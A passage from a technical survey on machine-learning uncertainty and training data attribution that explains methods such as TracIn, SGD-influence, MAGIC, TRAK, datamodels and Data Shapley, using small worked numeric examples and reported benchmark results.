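For the main test, Nodet and George used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and randomly merged each dataset's ten classes into two. They removed one original class from the training set and gave the images in another random labels. They measured how well each estimator picked out test images from the affected classes. In a second test, they continued training after either correcting the random labels or adding the missing class, and measured how well the estimators had predicted which misclassified images the model would then classify correctly. The scores are the probability that an affected or improved image ranks above another image, averaged over five runs.

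| Test | Ho | HeC3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the noisy class, MNIST | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Find the noisy class, Fashion-MNIST | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Find the missing class, MNIST | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Find the missing class, Fashion-MNIST | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Improvement after correcting labels, MNIST | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Improvement after correcting labels, Fashion-MNIST | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
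| Improvement after adding data, MNIST | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Improvement after adding data, Fashion-MNIST | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The ratio identifies the noisy class almost perfectly. The missing class is much harder to identify, and its scores on Fashion-MNIST varied by about 0.2 between runs. Nodet and George label the ratio Ho/HeC3 for the improvement tests, but their discussion only makes sense for HeC3/Ho.

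Nodet and George conclude that labels need cleaning when HeC3 is high and Ho is low, and that more data is needed when both are high. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less so. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio, which is supposed to indicate noise, was also the best predictor of improvement after adding data, though its lead was well within the variation between runs. The improved images also probably came mostly from the affected classes, so the second test partly repeats the first.

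HeC3 and Ho work reasonably well as general measures of uncertainty and need much less computation than an ensemble. On CIFAR-10, HeC3 assigned higher uncertainty to a wrong prediction than to a right one 86% of the time for a ResNet, compared with 88% for an ensemble of ten networks. For a vision transformer, the figures were 75% and 80%. Nodet and George report that both estimators take minutes to compute, while training the ensemble of transformers takes hours.

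The method treats classification as regression, with targets of 1 and −1, so it doesn't yet cover the way classifiers and language models are usually trained. EK-FAC can also produce leverages above 1, although a true leverage can't exceed 1, so Nodet and George cap them at 0.9999. At that cap the correction multiplies a residual by 10,000, so a single such example could dominate the estimate.

### The dispute over the split

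In the table of three groups, the noisy group has nine times the noise variance of the ordinary one, and its estimated mean is also nine times as uncertain. Noise makes the right model harder to learn, so it raises epistemic uncertainty too. Either more examples or cleaner labels would reduce that epistemic uncertainty.

Adding a feature can replace aleatoric uncertainty with epistemic uncertainty. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) shows two classes that overlap when plotted on one feature, so aleatoric uncertainty is high. A second feature separates the classes but leaves more empty space between the examples, so epistemic uncertainty rises.

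Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an extreme case, restated here with two independent fair coins. The first coin is the outcome to predict, and the second is an unknown fact about the world. At first, knowing the second coin would not help predict the first, so the one bit of uncertainty about the outcome is all aleatoric. A sensor then reports whether the coins match. The outcome is still equally likely to be heads or tails, but knowing the second coin would now reveal it, so the whole bit has become epistemic.

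Error can also come from the model class. A straight line fitted to curved data leaves some error however many examples there are. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because no amount of data removes it within that model class, while others call it epistemic because a better model would remove it (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025, *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*). According to *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025), common methods that ignore such errors overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

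Young mainly objects to the idea that more data always reduces epistemic uncertainty. Suppose all training examples come from place A, where labels are random, while a single hidden coin flip decides every label at place B. A prediction for B then has one bit of epistemic uncertainty, which one example from B would remove but a million more from A would not reduce. Young therefore distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce from uncertainty that requires data from elsewhere. The missing classes in Nodet and George's experiment cause the second kind, since more data from the same source would never have included them.

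### Whether estimators separate the two in practice

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested the usual entropy split on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods to which the split applies. If the two estimates nearly always rise and fall together, they are little help in deciding which remedy an input needs.

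Correlation alone does not prove failure. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) points out that even perfect estimators must correlate if the true uncertainties are related. For example, ImageNet has relatively few ambiguous images, so models are also less familiar with them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45, well below what they observed. But they had to use the models' own epistemic estimates to calculate that limit, so it is uncertain.

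They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between two estimators, the output of an ordinary network and the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image lies from the training data. The Mahalanobis method was best at detecting corrupted images and had no correlation with disagreement between human labellers, which served as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. But it had been tuned on the same type and strength of corruption as the test, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption was stronger.

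Young proves that if training leads every ensemble member to the same predictor, their disagreement can fall to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same. If the members instead fit a fixed dataset exactly, their disagreement can reflect only their random starting parameters, and the training configuration sets its scale.

### Defining the split by its remedy

Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, defend the distinction and suggest that we could define the two kinds by what reduces them. They expect these effects on average:

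| Action | Epistemic uncertainty | Aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| More labelled examples | Falls | No effect |
| Better modelling assumptions | Falls | No effect |
| More features | Usually rises | Falls, or stays the same |
| Less noise | Falls | Falls strongly |

On this view, noise and epistemic uncertainty can overlap without contradiction, because adding examples still affects only the epistemic uncertainty. Heiss and colleagues also reply that the dispute about model classes disappears once the model is flexible enough. In their experiments on six text classification datasets, more training examples lowered the estimated epistemic uncertainty of large ensembles on all six, while the aleatoric estimate rose on some and fell on others. They call these experiments far too limited and the estimates noisy.

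Young answers that such a definition makes reducibility depend on how somebody collects the data, which the example with two places is meant to show. The two positions seem to differ little in practice. Heiss and colleagues already say that new examples mainly help in the region they come from, so both positions require a decision about where to collect data before calling an uncertainty reducible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) likewise argues for starting from the decision at hand and considering the different datasets one might observe.

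Heiss and colleagues acknowledge that the definition also depends on what counts as an example. If each hospital patient is one example, more frequent readings add features and the uncertainty they remove is aleatoric, but if each reading is an example, the same uncertainty is epistemic.

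## Following an example's effect through the training run

Influence functions use only the finished model and assume it is at an optimum, so they can miss an example the model has learned perfectly, such as $(0,1)$ in the earlier model with two weights. That example's gradient was large when training first used it but had vanished by the end. Several methods instead use a record of the training run, which would still contain the early gradient.

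Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it. Each step averages the gradients of a small batch of examples and moves the parameters in the opposite direction by an amount proportional to the learning rate. In *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) asked how the final parameters would differ if a run were repeated with the same starting point and batches but without one example. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) define a single-step version, the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, as the change in the query's final loss if training had skipped the example at that step and otherwise continued as before.

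A three-step run is enough to compare the methods. The model predicts $wx$, the loss is $\frac12(wx-y)^2$, the learning rate is 0.1, and each batch contains one example. The query has input 1 and target 2.

| Step | Example | Weight after the step | Query's loss | Weight if step 1 is skipped | Difference in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | A: input 1, target 5 | 0.5 | 1.125 | 0 | −0.5 |
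| 2 | B: input 2, target 2 | 0.7 | 0.845 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| 3 | C: input 1, target 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.53 | −0.27 |

Without A, the query's final loss would be 1.08 instead of 0.72. The effect of skipping A is therefore 0.36, and A was helping.

### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which scores a training example by adding up how much the query's loss fell at the steps that used it. In the table, A gets 0.875, B gets 0.28 and C gets 0.125. These scores add up to 1.28, the total fall in the query's loss over training.

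A's score is more than twice the effect of skipping it, because without A, B and C would have moved the weight further. TracIn attributes the changes that happened during training to individual examples and ignores how later steps would have compensated for a missing one. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage when the data contain duplicates, since both copies get credit even if removing one would change nothing.

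With larger batches, nobody can observe the fall in loss due to one example, so TracIn estimates it from gradients:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

where $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$, $b$ is its size and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. For A this gives $0.1\times(-2)\times(-5)=1$, a little above the true 0.875. The practical version evaluates the gradients only at a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training.

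Pruthi and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, then used TracIn to rank every image by its estimated influence on its own loss. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50% for influence functions, which they applied only to the network's last layer. The ranking is useful for finding bad labels, but the experiment doesn't test whether TracIn's scores predict the effect of removing an example.

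### SGD-influence

Hara and colleagues' method, SGD-influence, carries the perturbation through every later step. Skipping A lowers the weight by 0.5. The step on B then raises the lower weight more than the higher one, which shrinks the difference. The curvature of B's loss is $x^2=4$, so a fraction $1-0.1\times4=0.6$ of the difference remains. The curvature of C's loss is 1, so 0.9 of that remains after C. The final difference is $-0.5\times0.6\times0.9=-0.27$, as in the table. The gradient of the query's loss at the final weight is −1.2, so the predicted change in loss is 0.324, close to the true 0.36.

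For an example $z$ skipped at step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps, the general formula is

$$L(q,\theta'_T)-L(q,\theta_T)\approx\frac{\eta_s}{b}\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^\top\left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\right]\nabla L(z,\theta_s).$$

Here $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on batch $t$, and the product is ordered with later steps on the left. If training used the example several times, Hara and colleagues sum the terms for those steps.

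The formula's result depends on when training used the example. If the order had been B, C, A, skipping A would have lowered the final weight by 0.447 instead of 0.27, because no later step would have made up for it. For the model with two weights, trained with one step per example and a learning rate of 1, the formula correctly gives a change of −1 in the prediction for $(0,1)$. The target quantity must be the prediction here, because the gradient of the loss is zero where the fit is perfect.

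To compute the scores, a program starts with the query's gradient at the end of training and works backwards through the training steps. At each step, it takes the dot product of this gradient with the gradient of each example in the batch, then updates the query's gradient with one Hessian-vector product. One backward pass therefore scores all the training examples for one query.

Hara and colleagues compared the scores with reruns on sets of 200 training examples, using Kendall's tau, a measure of rank agreement that is 1 when two orders are identical. For logistic regression on three datasets, tau was 0.93 to 0.95 for SGD-influence and 0.70 to 0.85 for influence functions. For networks with two layers of eight units, it was 0.45 to 0.75 for SGD-influence and 0.27 to 0.54 for influence functions.

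In a second test, with larger networks, removing the examples that seemed most harmful reduced errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Tracing the examples' effects back through only the last of 20 epochs worked about as well as tracing them through all 20. But the retraining left the examples out of only the last epoch, which favours the shorter calculation.

### SOURCE and its segments

A long run has too many steps to go through one by one for every query. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduces SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradients and curvature as constant within each. The long product then has a shortcut. In a direction with curvature $h$, a segment of $K$ steps multiplies any earlier perturbation by

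$$(1-\eta h)^K\approx e^{-\eta Kh},$$

and the effects of using an example throughout the segment add up to its gradient times $(1-e^{-\eta Kh})/h$, apart from a constant.

Suppose a segment has 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. In a direction with curvature 1, the earlier perturbation disappears and the second factor is 1, which is the inverse curvature an influence function would use. In a direction with curvature 0.01, 37% of the earlier perturbation survives and the second factor is 63, where an influence function would use 100. SOURCE therefore agrees with influence functions in directions where training has settled and gives smaller effects where it has not.

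Wang and colleagues, who developed ASTRA, explain that SOURCE calculates these exponentials with the directions from EK-FAC. With more segments, SOURCE follows changes in curvature more closely but needs more computation and memory. It also treats the segments as statistically independent, although each one starts where the last one ended.

### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid these approximations by differentiating through the whole run. They give every training example a weight that multiplies its loss, where 1 means normal use and 0 means removal. The final loss on a query is then a function of these weights, and the chain rule gives its derivative:

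1. Compute the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final parameters.
2. Go back one step, restore the model as it was then, and compute how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the query's loss through the step.
3. Add the results to those examples' scores, convert the gradient into one for the restored model, and repeat from step 2 until the start of training.

The derivative is exact whichever optimiser the run used. The prediction is still approximate, because it extends a straight line from a weight of 1 to a weight of 0. MAGIC would also predict 0.324 instead of 0.36 for example A.

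Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets containing 1% of the training data and retrained with the same starting point and data order. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between their predicted losses and the actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%.

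The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods because they estimate the average effect over new training runs, whereas MAGIC predicts the effect in an exact repeat of one run. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that people often want to know about the particular model they have. They also note that averaging MAGIC's predictions over several seeds would estimate the average effect.

Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. One query on CIFAR-10 took about 15 minutes on a single processor, far less than EK-FAC needed, but a thousand queries would take as much computation as several thousand training runs. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by combining queries. One backward pass can score any weighted sum of queries, so if two queries depend on the training data in nearly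 the same way, one pass is almost enough for both. They choose the combinations from the similarity of the queries' gradients and estimate each query's scores from the results.

MAGIC also requires training to be smooth: a small change in the data weights must not change the derivative abruptly. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point often helps, but the scores then leave out the influence of the data during those steps.

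Long runs are a more serious problem. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained a model with 86 million parameters from scratch on web text and arithmetic. As they worked backward through its 30,518 training steps, the gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At 0.4%, it would grow by a factor of more than $10^{52}$ over the whole run, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the gradient's size kept the scores finite, but their correlations with retraining were only 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds, which is indistinguishable from chance with 12 retrained models per seed.

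The method worked much better over short stretches of training. For a larger model with 152 million parameters, median correlations in four 100-step windows were between 0.86 and 0.99. Simple gradient products at one checkpoint, much like single-checkpoint TracIn, gave correlations near zero. Ilyas and Engstrom's language-model results came from fine-tuning, so they don't conflict with the failure over a long run from scratch.

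### Three sources of error

Deng and colleagues distinguish three sources of error in such estimates: a formula that doesn't match the training procedure, approximations in the method, and noise in the computing system, such as rounding. The noise also affects the "true" effects, which are measured by retraining, but it seemed small in their experiments.

The largest mismatch was the optimiser. SGD-influence assumes plain SGD, but most large models use AdamW, which keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Suppose the first batch has two examples, whose gradients for some weight are 3 and 1. Skipping the second example would shorten an SGD step by a quarter. AdamW's first step divides the gradient by its own size, so the weight moves by about the learning rate with or without the second example. Skipping it still changes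 the running averages, and therefore the later steps.

Their method, AdamW-influence, removes the example from the gradient and follows the change through the parameters and both averages. The table gives rank correlations between estimated and true effects for models trained with AdamW.

| Model | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.00005 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 91% |
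| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 102% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 77% |
| Small image network | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 50% |
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.09 | 500% |

When Deng and colleagues trained the image networks with SGD instead, SGD-influence was better, which confirms that the formula has to match the optimiser.

The least useful scores in the table show the largest relative gain. Their correlation rose sixfold, from 0.015 to 0.09, only because it started close to zero. If the scores and true effects are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.09 means that the example with the higher score has the larger effect in about 53% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For GPT-2's correlation of 0.83, it does in about 82% of pairs.

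Most of the remaining error comes from treating each step as linear. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, now at 1, its loss is $\theta^4/4$, and the skipped example had a gradient of −5. At a learning rate of 0.1, skipping the example would have left the parameter at 0.5. After one more step, the true difference between the two runs is 0.4125, but the linear formula gives 0.35, which is 15% too small. At a learning rate of 0.01, the difference starts at 0.05 and the error after the next step is only 0.15%. The error is smaller because the lower rate reduces both the initial difference and the size of the next step.

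Each further step adds its own error to those carried over from earlier steps. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.0001, doubling the number of training examples, which also doubled the number of steps from 48 to 96, cut the correlation from 0.67 to 0.33. At a tenth of that learning rate, the correlation fell only from 0.81 to 0.79. For examples used in the image networks' last few training steps, the ranking within a batch was nearly perfect at every learning rate tested.

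Scores over a short horizon can therefore be useful even when scores for the full run are not. Deng and colleagues used AdamW-influence to choose training examples during a run by their predicted effect a few steps later. For a small digit classifier, the best horizon they tried was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 25 steps at 0.0001. They also derived a way to estimate each score's error without retraining, and these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors.

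### What to save during training

| Method | What to keep from training | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | A few checkpoints and the learning rates | Gradients of all examples at each checkpoint |
| SOURCE | Checkpoints from each segment | Gradients and curvature for each segment |
| SGD-influence (original version) | Parameters, learning rate and batch members at every step | One pass back through the run per query |
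| AdamW-influence | Each example's gradient at every step, and AdamW's averages | One pass back through the run for all queries |
| MAGIC | Everything needed to repeat the run exactly | Three to five training runs per query |

Saving a model's billion parameters at every step of a 10,000-step run would take 20 terabytes, at two bytes per parameter. AdamW-influence also needs a matrix with as many rows as the model has parameters and three times as many columns. Deng and colleagues therefore track only a random selection of parameters in their language models and average over ten such selections. MAGIC can save fewer states and recompute the rest, but only if the software can reproduce the run.

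The people who train a model are thus the main users of these methods, and they must usually decide to use them before training starts. Liu and colleagues' software makes this easier because it can record the gradients of single examples without changes to an existing program's training loop. Someone who fine-tunes a published model can trace the effects of the fine-tuning data but not the original training data. If the developer has also published checkpoints and the original data, an outsider can use TracIn, but the final parameters alone are not enough for any of the five methods.

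## Measuring influence by retraining on subsets

Researchers with the training data and enough computing power can retrain a model instead of estimating what retraining would do. But even exact leave-one-out effects can mislead. Suppose a training set has three examples, A, B and C. A and B are duplicates, and training on either or both raises accuracy by 0.6. C adds another 0.2 whatever else is present. Removing only A or only B doesn't change accuracy, because its duplicate remains. The leave-one-out effects of A, B and C are therefore 0, 0 and 0.2, although A and B together provide three quarters of the gain. Measuring their joint effect requires training a model without either.

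### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, train on many random subsets and look for a pattern in the results. A datamodel is a simple function that predicts a network's output on one query from a list of the training examples that were present. To build one, they:

1. draw a random subset that contains a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the training set;
2. train a network on it and record the query's margin, which is the raw score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class;
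3. repeat this many times;
4. fit a linear function to the results,

$$g(S')=\theta_0+\sum_{i\in S'}\theta_i .$$

The weight $\theta_i$ is the score of training example $i$. The fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty that sets many weights to zero.

Suppose there is no penalty and a coin flip decides whether each example in the set of three is included. When A is present, the pair contributes 0.6. When A is absent, B is present half the time, so the pair contributes 0.3 on average. A's weight is the difference, 0.3. B's weight is also 0.3, and C's is 0.2.

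Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one processor, so a machine with eight processors could train 40,000 a day. They used the same networks to fit a datamodel for each of the 10,000 test images. Because each datamodel has 50,000 weights to fit, the penalty greatly improved predictions. Datamodels fitted without it on 300,000 networks predicted less accurately than those fitted with it on 10,000.

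On new random halves of the training set, the correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99, with the actual margins averaged over 100 networks per subset. This is surprisingly good for a linear function, but the figure pools all the test images. Some images have a large margin whichever half the network is trained on, so a predictor that always gave each image its own average margin would also correlate well. Ilyas and colleagues show that the linear relationship also holds within single images, but the pooled correlation doesn't measure how closely it holds there.

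A harder test used datamodels to search, for each of 300 test images, for a small set of training images whose removal would make networks misclassify the test image on average. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 of the 50,000 training images was enough, whereas the best alternative search needed over 600. Retraining without the sets found using datamodels confirmed the misclassification for more than 90% of the 300 test images.

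The size of the subsets affects the weights. If each of the three examples is included with probability 0.9, A's weight is only 0.06, because B is nearly always there to replace it. If the probability is 0.1, A's weight is 0.54. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a plane against a blue sky. Large subsets always contain other such planes, so no single one gets much weight. Small subsets reveal the group's effect, but they can obscure the few images on which an unusual query depends.

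### TRAK

Few people can train 300,000 networks. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, aim for similar predictions from between 5 and 100. Their method has five steps:

1. It treats the network's output as linear in the parameters, close to their trained values. The output is the log-odds of the correct class, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The network then becomes a logistic regression whose input features are the gradients of the output.
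2. It compresses each gradient from millions of numbers to a few thousand by random projection.
3. It applies a standard leave-one-out formula for logistic regression, slightly simplified. With $\phi$ for a compressed gradient, $\Phi$ for the matrix of all the training examples' compressed gradients and $p_i$ for the probability of example $i$'s correct class, the score is

$$\tau_i(q)=\phi(q)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i).$$

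4. It averages over several networks, each trained on a different random subset.
5. It sets small scores to zero, where this helps.

Random projection works because it preserves dot products on average. For example, the gradients $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ have a dot product of 4. A simple projection multiplies each position by a random sign, the same for both gradients, and adds up the entries. If the two signs are equal, the sums are 3 and 3, or −3 and −3, and their product is 9. If the signs differ, the product is −1. The two cases are equally likely, so the average product is 4. A single projection is very noisy, but averaging over thousands removes much of the noise.

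Park and colleagues point out that the formula in step 3 is also an influence function with the Gauss-Newton matrix, so it shares the weakness that $1-p_i$ is close to zero for an example the network has learned well. Step 4 probably helps, because the average includes networks that were not trained on the example, for which $p_i$ may be lower.

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, analyse TRAK's errors mathematically. The leave-one-out formula adds little error, but the linear approximation and the projection can add a lot, so TRAK does not preserve the exact ranking of training examples, though it still separates strong influences from weak ones. If the projection has 1% as many dimensions as the network has parameters, then by their bounds scores shrink roughly a hundredfold for a training example that is identical to the query and tenfold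 for an unrelated one. If the identical example's score was originally fifty times larger than the unrelated one's, it would then be only about five times larger.

The main results assume fewer parameters than training examples, but most deep networks have more. Park and colleagues found that adding dimensions to the projection improved the scores only up to a point. They suggest that a smaller projection is a useful simplification, which would partly offset its errors.

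### The linear datamodelling score

To compare TRAK with other methods, Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodelling score (LDS), the retraining test that Hong and colleagues later used to compare approximations of the Hessian. For random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of equal size, it is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the retrained networks' average outputs on the query, $\bar f(q;S_j)$, and the summed scores of the examples in each subset:

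$$\mathrm{LDS}(q)=\rho\Bigl(\bigl\{\bar f(q;S_j)\bigr\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Bigl\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i(q)\Bigr\}_{j=1}^{m}\Bigr).$$

Park and colleagues trained five networks on each of 100 random halves of the training data and averaged the LDS over 2,000 queries. QNLI in the table is a language task in which a model judges whether a sentence answers a question. The numbers in brackets show how many networks TRAK and the datamodels needed.

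| Task | TRAK | Datamodels | TracIn | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20) | 0.199 (5,000) | 0.056 | 0.037 |
| QNLI | 0.416 (10) | 0.344 (20,000) | 0.077 | 0.114 |
| ImageNet | 0.188 (100) | 0.145 (30,000) | 0.008 | 0.037 |

TRAK clearly offered the best trade-off between accuracy and computing time in 2023. It took 20 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 2,500 minutes for datamodels, though datamodels can score higher when they use many more networks. Influence functions were at a disadvantage because Park and colleagues applied them only to the last layer, and they have since scored much higher with the ASTRA solver described earlier.

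Noise in the retrained networks limits the LDS any method can reach, so a low score may be better than it looks. Suppose the random seed causes nine times as much variance in a query's output as the choice of subset does. With five networks per subset, even perfect predictions would have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the measured outputs. With 50, the limit would be about 0.92. Scores are therefore hard to compare between experiments that use different numbers of networks per subset.

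A second limit is that adding up scores can't predict the output well unless the output is close to a linear function of which examples are present. Park and colleagues chose the log-odds partly because a linear function fits them better than it fits the loss.

The LDS measures how well a method predicts the combined effect of half the training set. That effect can depend on thousands of small influences, so a method could find the most important example and still score poorly. The LDS also ignores the scale of the scores and can stay the same when their signs change. All the subsets have the same size, so adding 5 to every example's score raises every sum by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. Adding a large enough positive or negative constant could therefore make every training example appear helpful or harmful without changing the LDS.

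Some recent figures are much higher because they come from an easier test. In experiments by Liu and colleagues with GPT-2, AdamW-influence reached a rank correlation of 0.845 and MAGIC reached 0.833. Each method's predictions were compared with the effect of removing single text sequences and otherwise repeating one run exactly, so the seed added no noise. The run was also only 16 steps long.

### Data Shapley

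Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2019, treats the training examples as players in a cooperative game. The value of a subset is the performance of a model trained on it, usually its test accuracy. In the set of three, A adds 0.6 in the half of the six possible orders where it comes before B and nothing in the rest, so its share is the average, 0.3. B's share is also 0.3, and C's is 0.2. The shares add up to the whole gain of 0.8, whereas the leave-one-out effects add up to 0.2.

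The datamodel with coin flips gave the same three numbers as the Shapley value, but the two methods usually differ. With three copies instead of two, the Shapley value gives each copy 0.2. The datamodel gives each 0.15, because a copy matters only when both of the others are absent, which happens a quarter of the time.

If shares of credit determine payments, dividing credit among duplicates lets owners earn more by submitting extra copies, even though the division seems fair. Suppose A and B are duplicates with different owners, who receive 0.3 each. If A's owner submits a second copy, each of the three copies gets 0.2, so that owner now receives 0.4 and B's owner 0.2, although the data are no more useful than before.

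Even approximating Shapley values can take thousands of training runs. In-Run Data Shapley needs only one, and divides the progress made in that run among the training examples. At each training step, the players are the examples in the batch, and the value of a subset is how much the query's loss would fall if the step used only those examples. The method estimates each example's share from gradients, adding curvature for more accuracy, and sums the shares over the steps.

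In the one-weight model from the previous section, the weight starts at 0, where the query's loss is 2, and the learning rate is 0.1. Suppose the first batch contains two copies of the example with input 1 and target 5, and the step adds up their gradients. One copy alone would move the weight to 0.5 and lower the loss by 0.875. Both together move it to 1 and lower the loss by 1.5, so adding the second copy lowers the loss by a further 0.625. Each copy's share is the average of 0.875 and 0.625, which is 0.75.

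If the copies instead come one after the other in separate steps, the first gets 0.875 and the second 0.57, although they are identical. Ordinary Data Shapley would treat them equally, because it measures how useful an example is to the training procedure over all the subsets that procedure might have been given. The single-run version measures what the example contributed to one model. Like TracIn, it ignores how later steps would have made up for a missing example. It is therefore better suited to crediting the sources of an existing model than to deciding which data to leave out next time.

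### Examples that change the spread

Two training runs on the same data usually give different models, and the effect of one example can be far smaller than that difference. Suppose the loss on a query varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02, and removing an example raises it by 0.001 on average. It would take about 3,200 runs with the example and 3,200 without it for the effect to be twice its standard error.

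Most methods average over the differences between random seeds. Park and colleagues do so because they reason that the training data cannot explain these differences. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that averaging discards variation worth explaining, because the data determine the distribution of models that training can produce, even though they do not determine which model a particular run produces.

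Let $\mu_{\mathcal D}$ be the distribution of models trained on the dataset $\mathcal D$, and let $m$ be a measurement of a model, such as its output on a query. Then $m_\#\mu_{\mathcal D}$ is the distribution of that measurement over training runs. The distributional influence of example $z$ is

$$\mathrm{DistInf}(z)=\Delta\bigl(m_\#\mu_{\mathcal D}\,\Vert\,m_\#\mu_{\mathcal D\setminus z}\bigr),$$

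where $\Delta$ is any measure of how two distributions differ. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest three: the change in the mean, the change in the variance, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose half of all training runs give an output of 4 and half give 6. Without example $z$, half give 1 and half give 9. The mean is 5 in both cases, so the ordinary influence of $z$ is zero. But removing $z$ raises the variance from 1 to 16, and the Wasserstein distance between the two output distributions is 3 because every outcome moves by 3.

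To estimate such changes without retraining on each reduced dataset, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train many models on the full data. For each run they calculate the response $r$, which is how fast the final parameters change as the example loses weight. At each step,

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,r_t+\frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\delta_t\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $H_t$ the batch's Hessian and $B$ the batch size, and $\delta_t$ is 1 if the batch contains $z$ and 0 otherwise. Reducing the example's weight from 1 to 0 changes the final parameters by about $r$, so adding $r$ to them approximates the model that the same run would have produced without $z$. If $r$ were the same in every run, all the models would move together. The spread changes only because the example affects different runs differently.

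The calculation runs forwards alongside training, so nobody has to store the earlier parameters. But each run covers only one training example or one fixed group, whereas SGD-influence works backwards and scores all the examples for one query.

The experiments are small demonstrations:

- On a dataset about concrete, they predicted how a network's outputs would change without a chosen part of the training data. The predicted distributions were closer to those from real retraining than the original models' were, which shows only that the method beats predicting no change.
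- In a regression with one input feature, removing one training point shifted the mean prediction most. Removing a different point shifted the mean only modestly but made the predictions vary sharply between runs.
- On MNIST, they searched for examples with a large effect on the variance and a small effect on the mean. Retraining confirmed both.

An ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty by measuring the spread across runs, so the variance version attributes that uncertainty to training examples. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest removing examples to make training more repeatable, but models that agree more are not necessarily more accurate.

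They also use the framework to defend influence functions, proving that under certain assumptions these approximate the response after long enough training, even if the loss has many minima. For example, if a model has one parameter with curvature $h$, the example's gradient is a constant $g$ and every step uses all $N$ training examples, the formula becomes $r_{t+1}=(1-\eta h)r_t+\eta g/N$. The response settles at $r=g/(Nh)$, which is exactly the influence function's estimate of the change in the parameter. With $g=2$, $h=0.5$, $\eta=0.1$ and $N=10$, the response is 0.16 after 10 steps and 0.398 after 100, and it approaches 0.4.

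This helps to explain why influence functions can work for networks that break the assumptions of the original derivation, but they still fail on examples that a network fits perfectly. In the model with two weights, the response to the example $(0,1)$ is −1 after one training step on it, which correctly predicts the effect of removal. After a second step on the same example, the response is 0, because the model still learns the example completely when its weight is slightly reduced. Removing the example would still change the prediction by 1.

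### When scores do not add up

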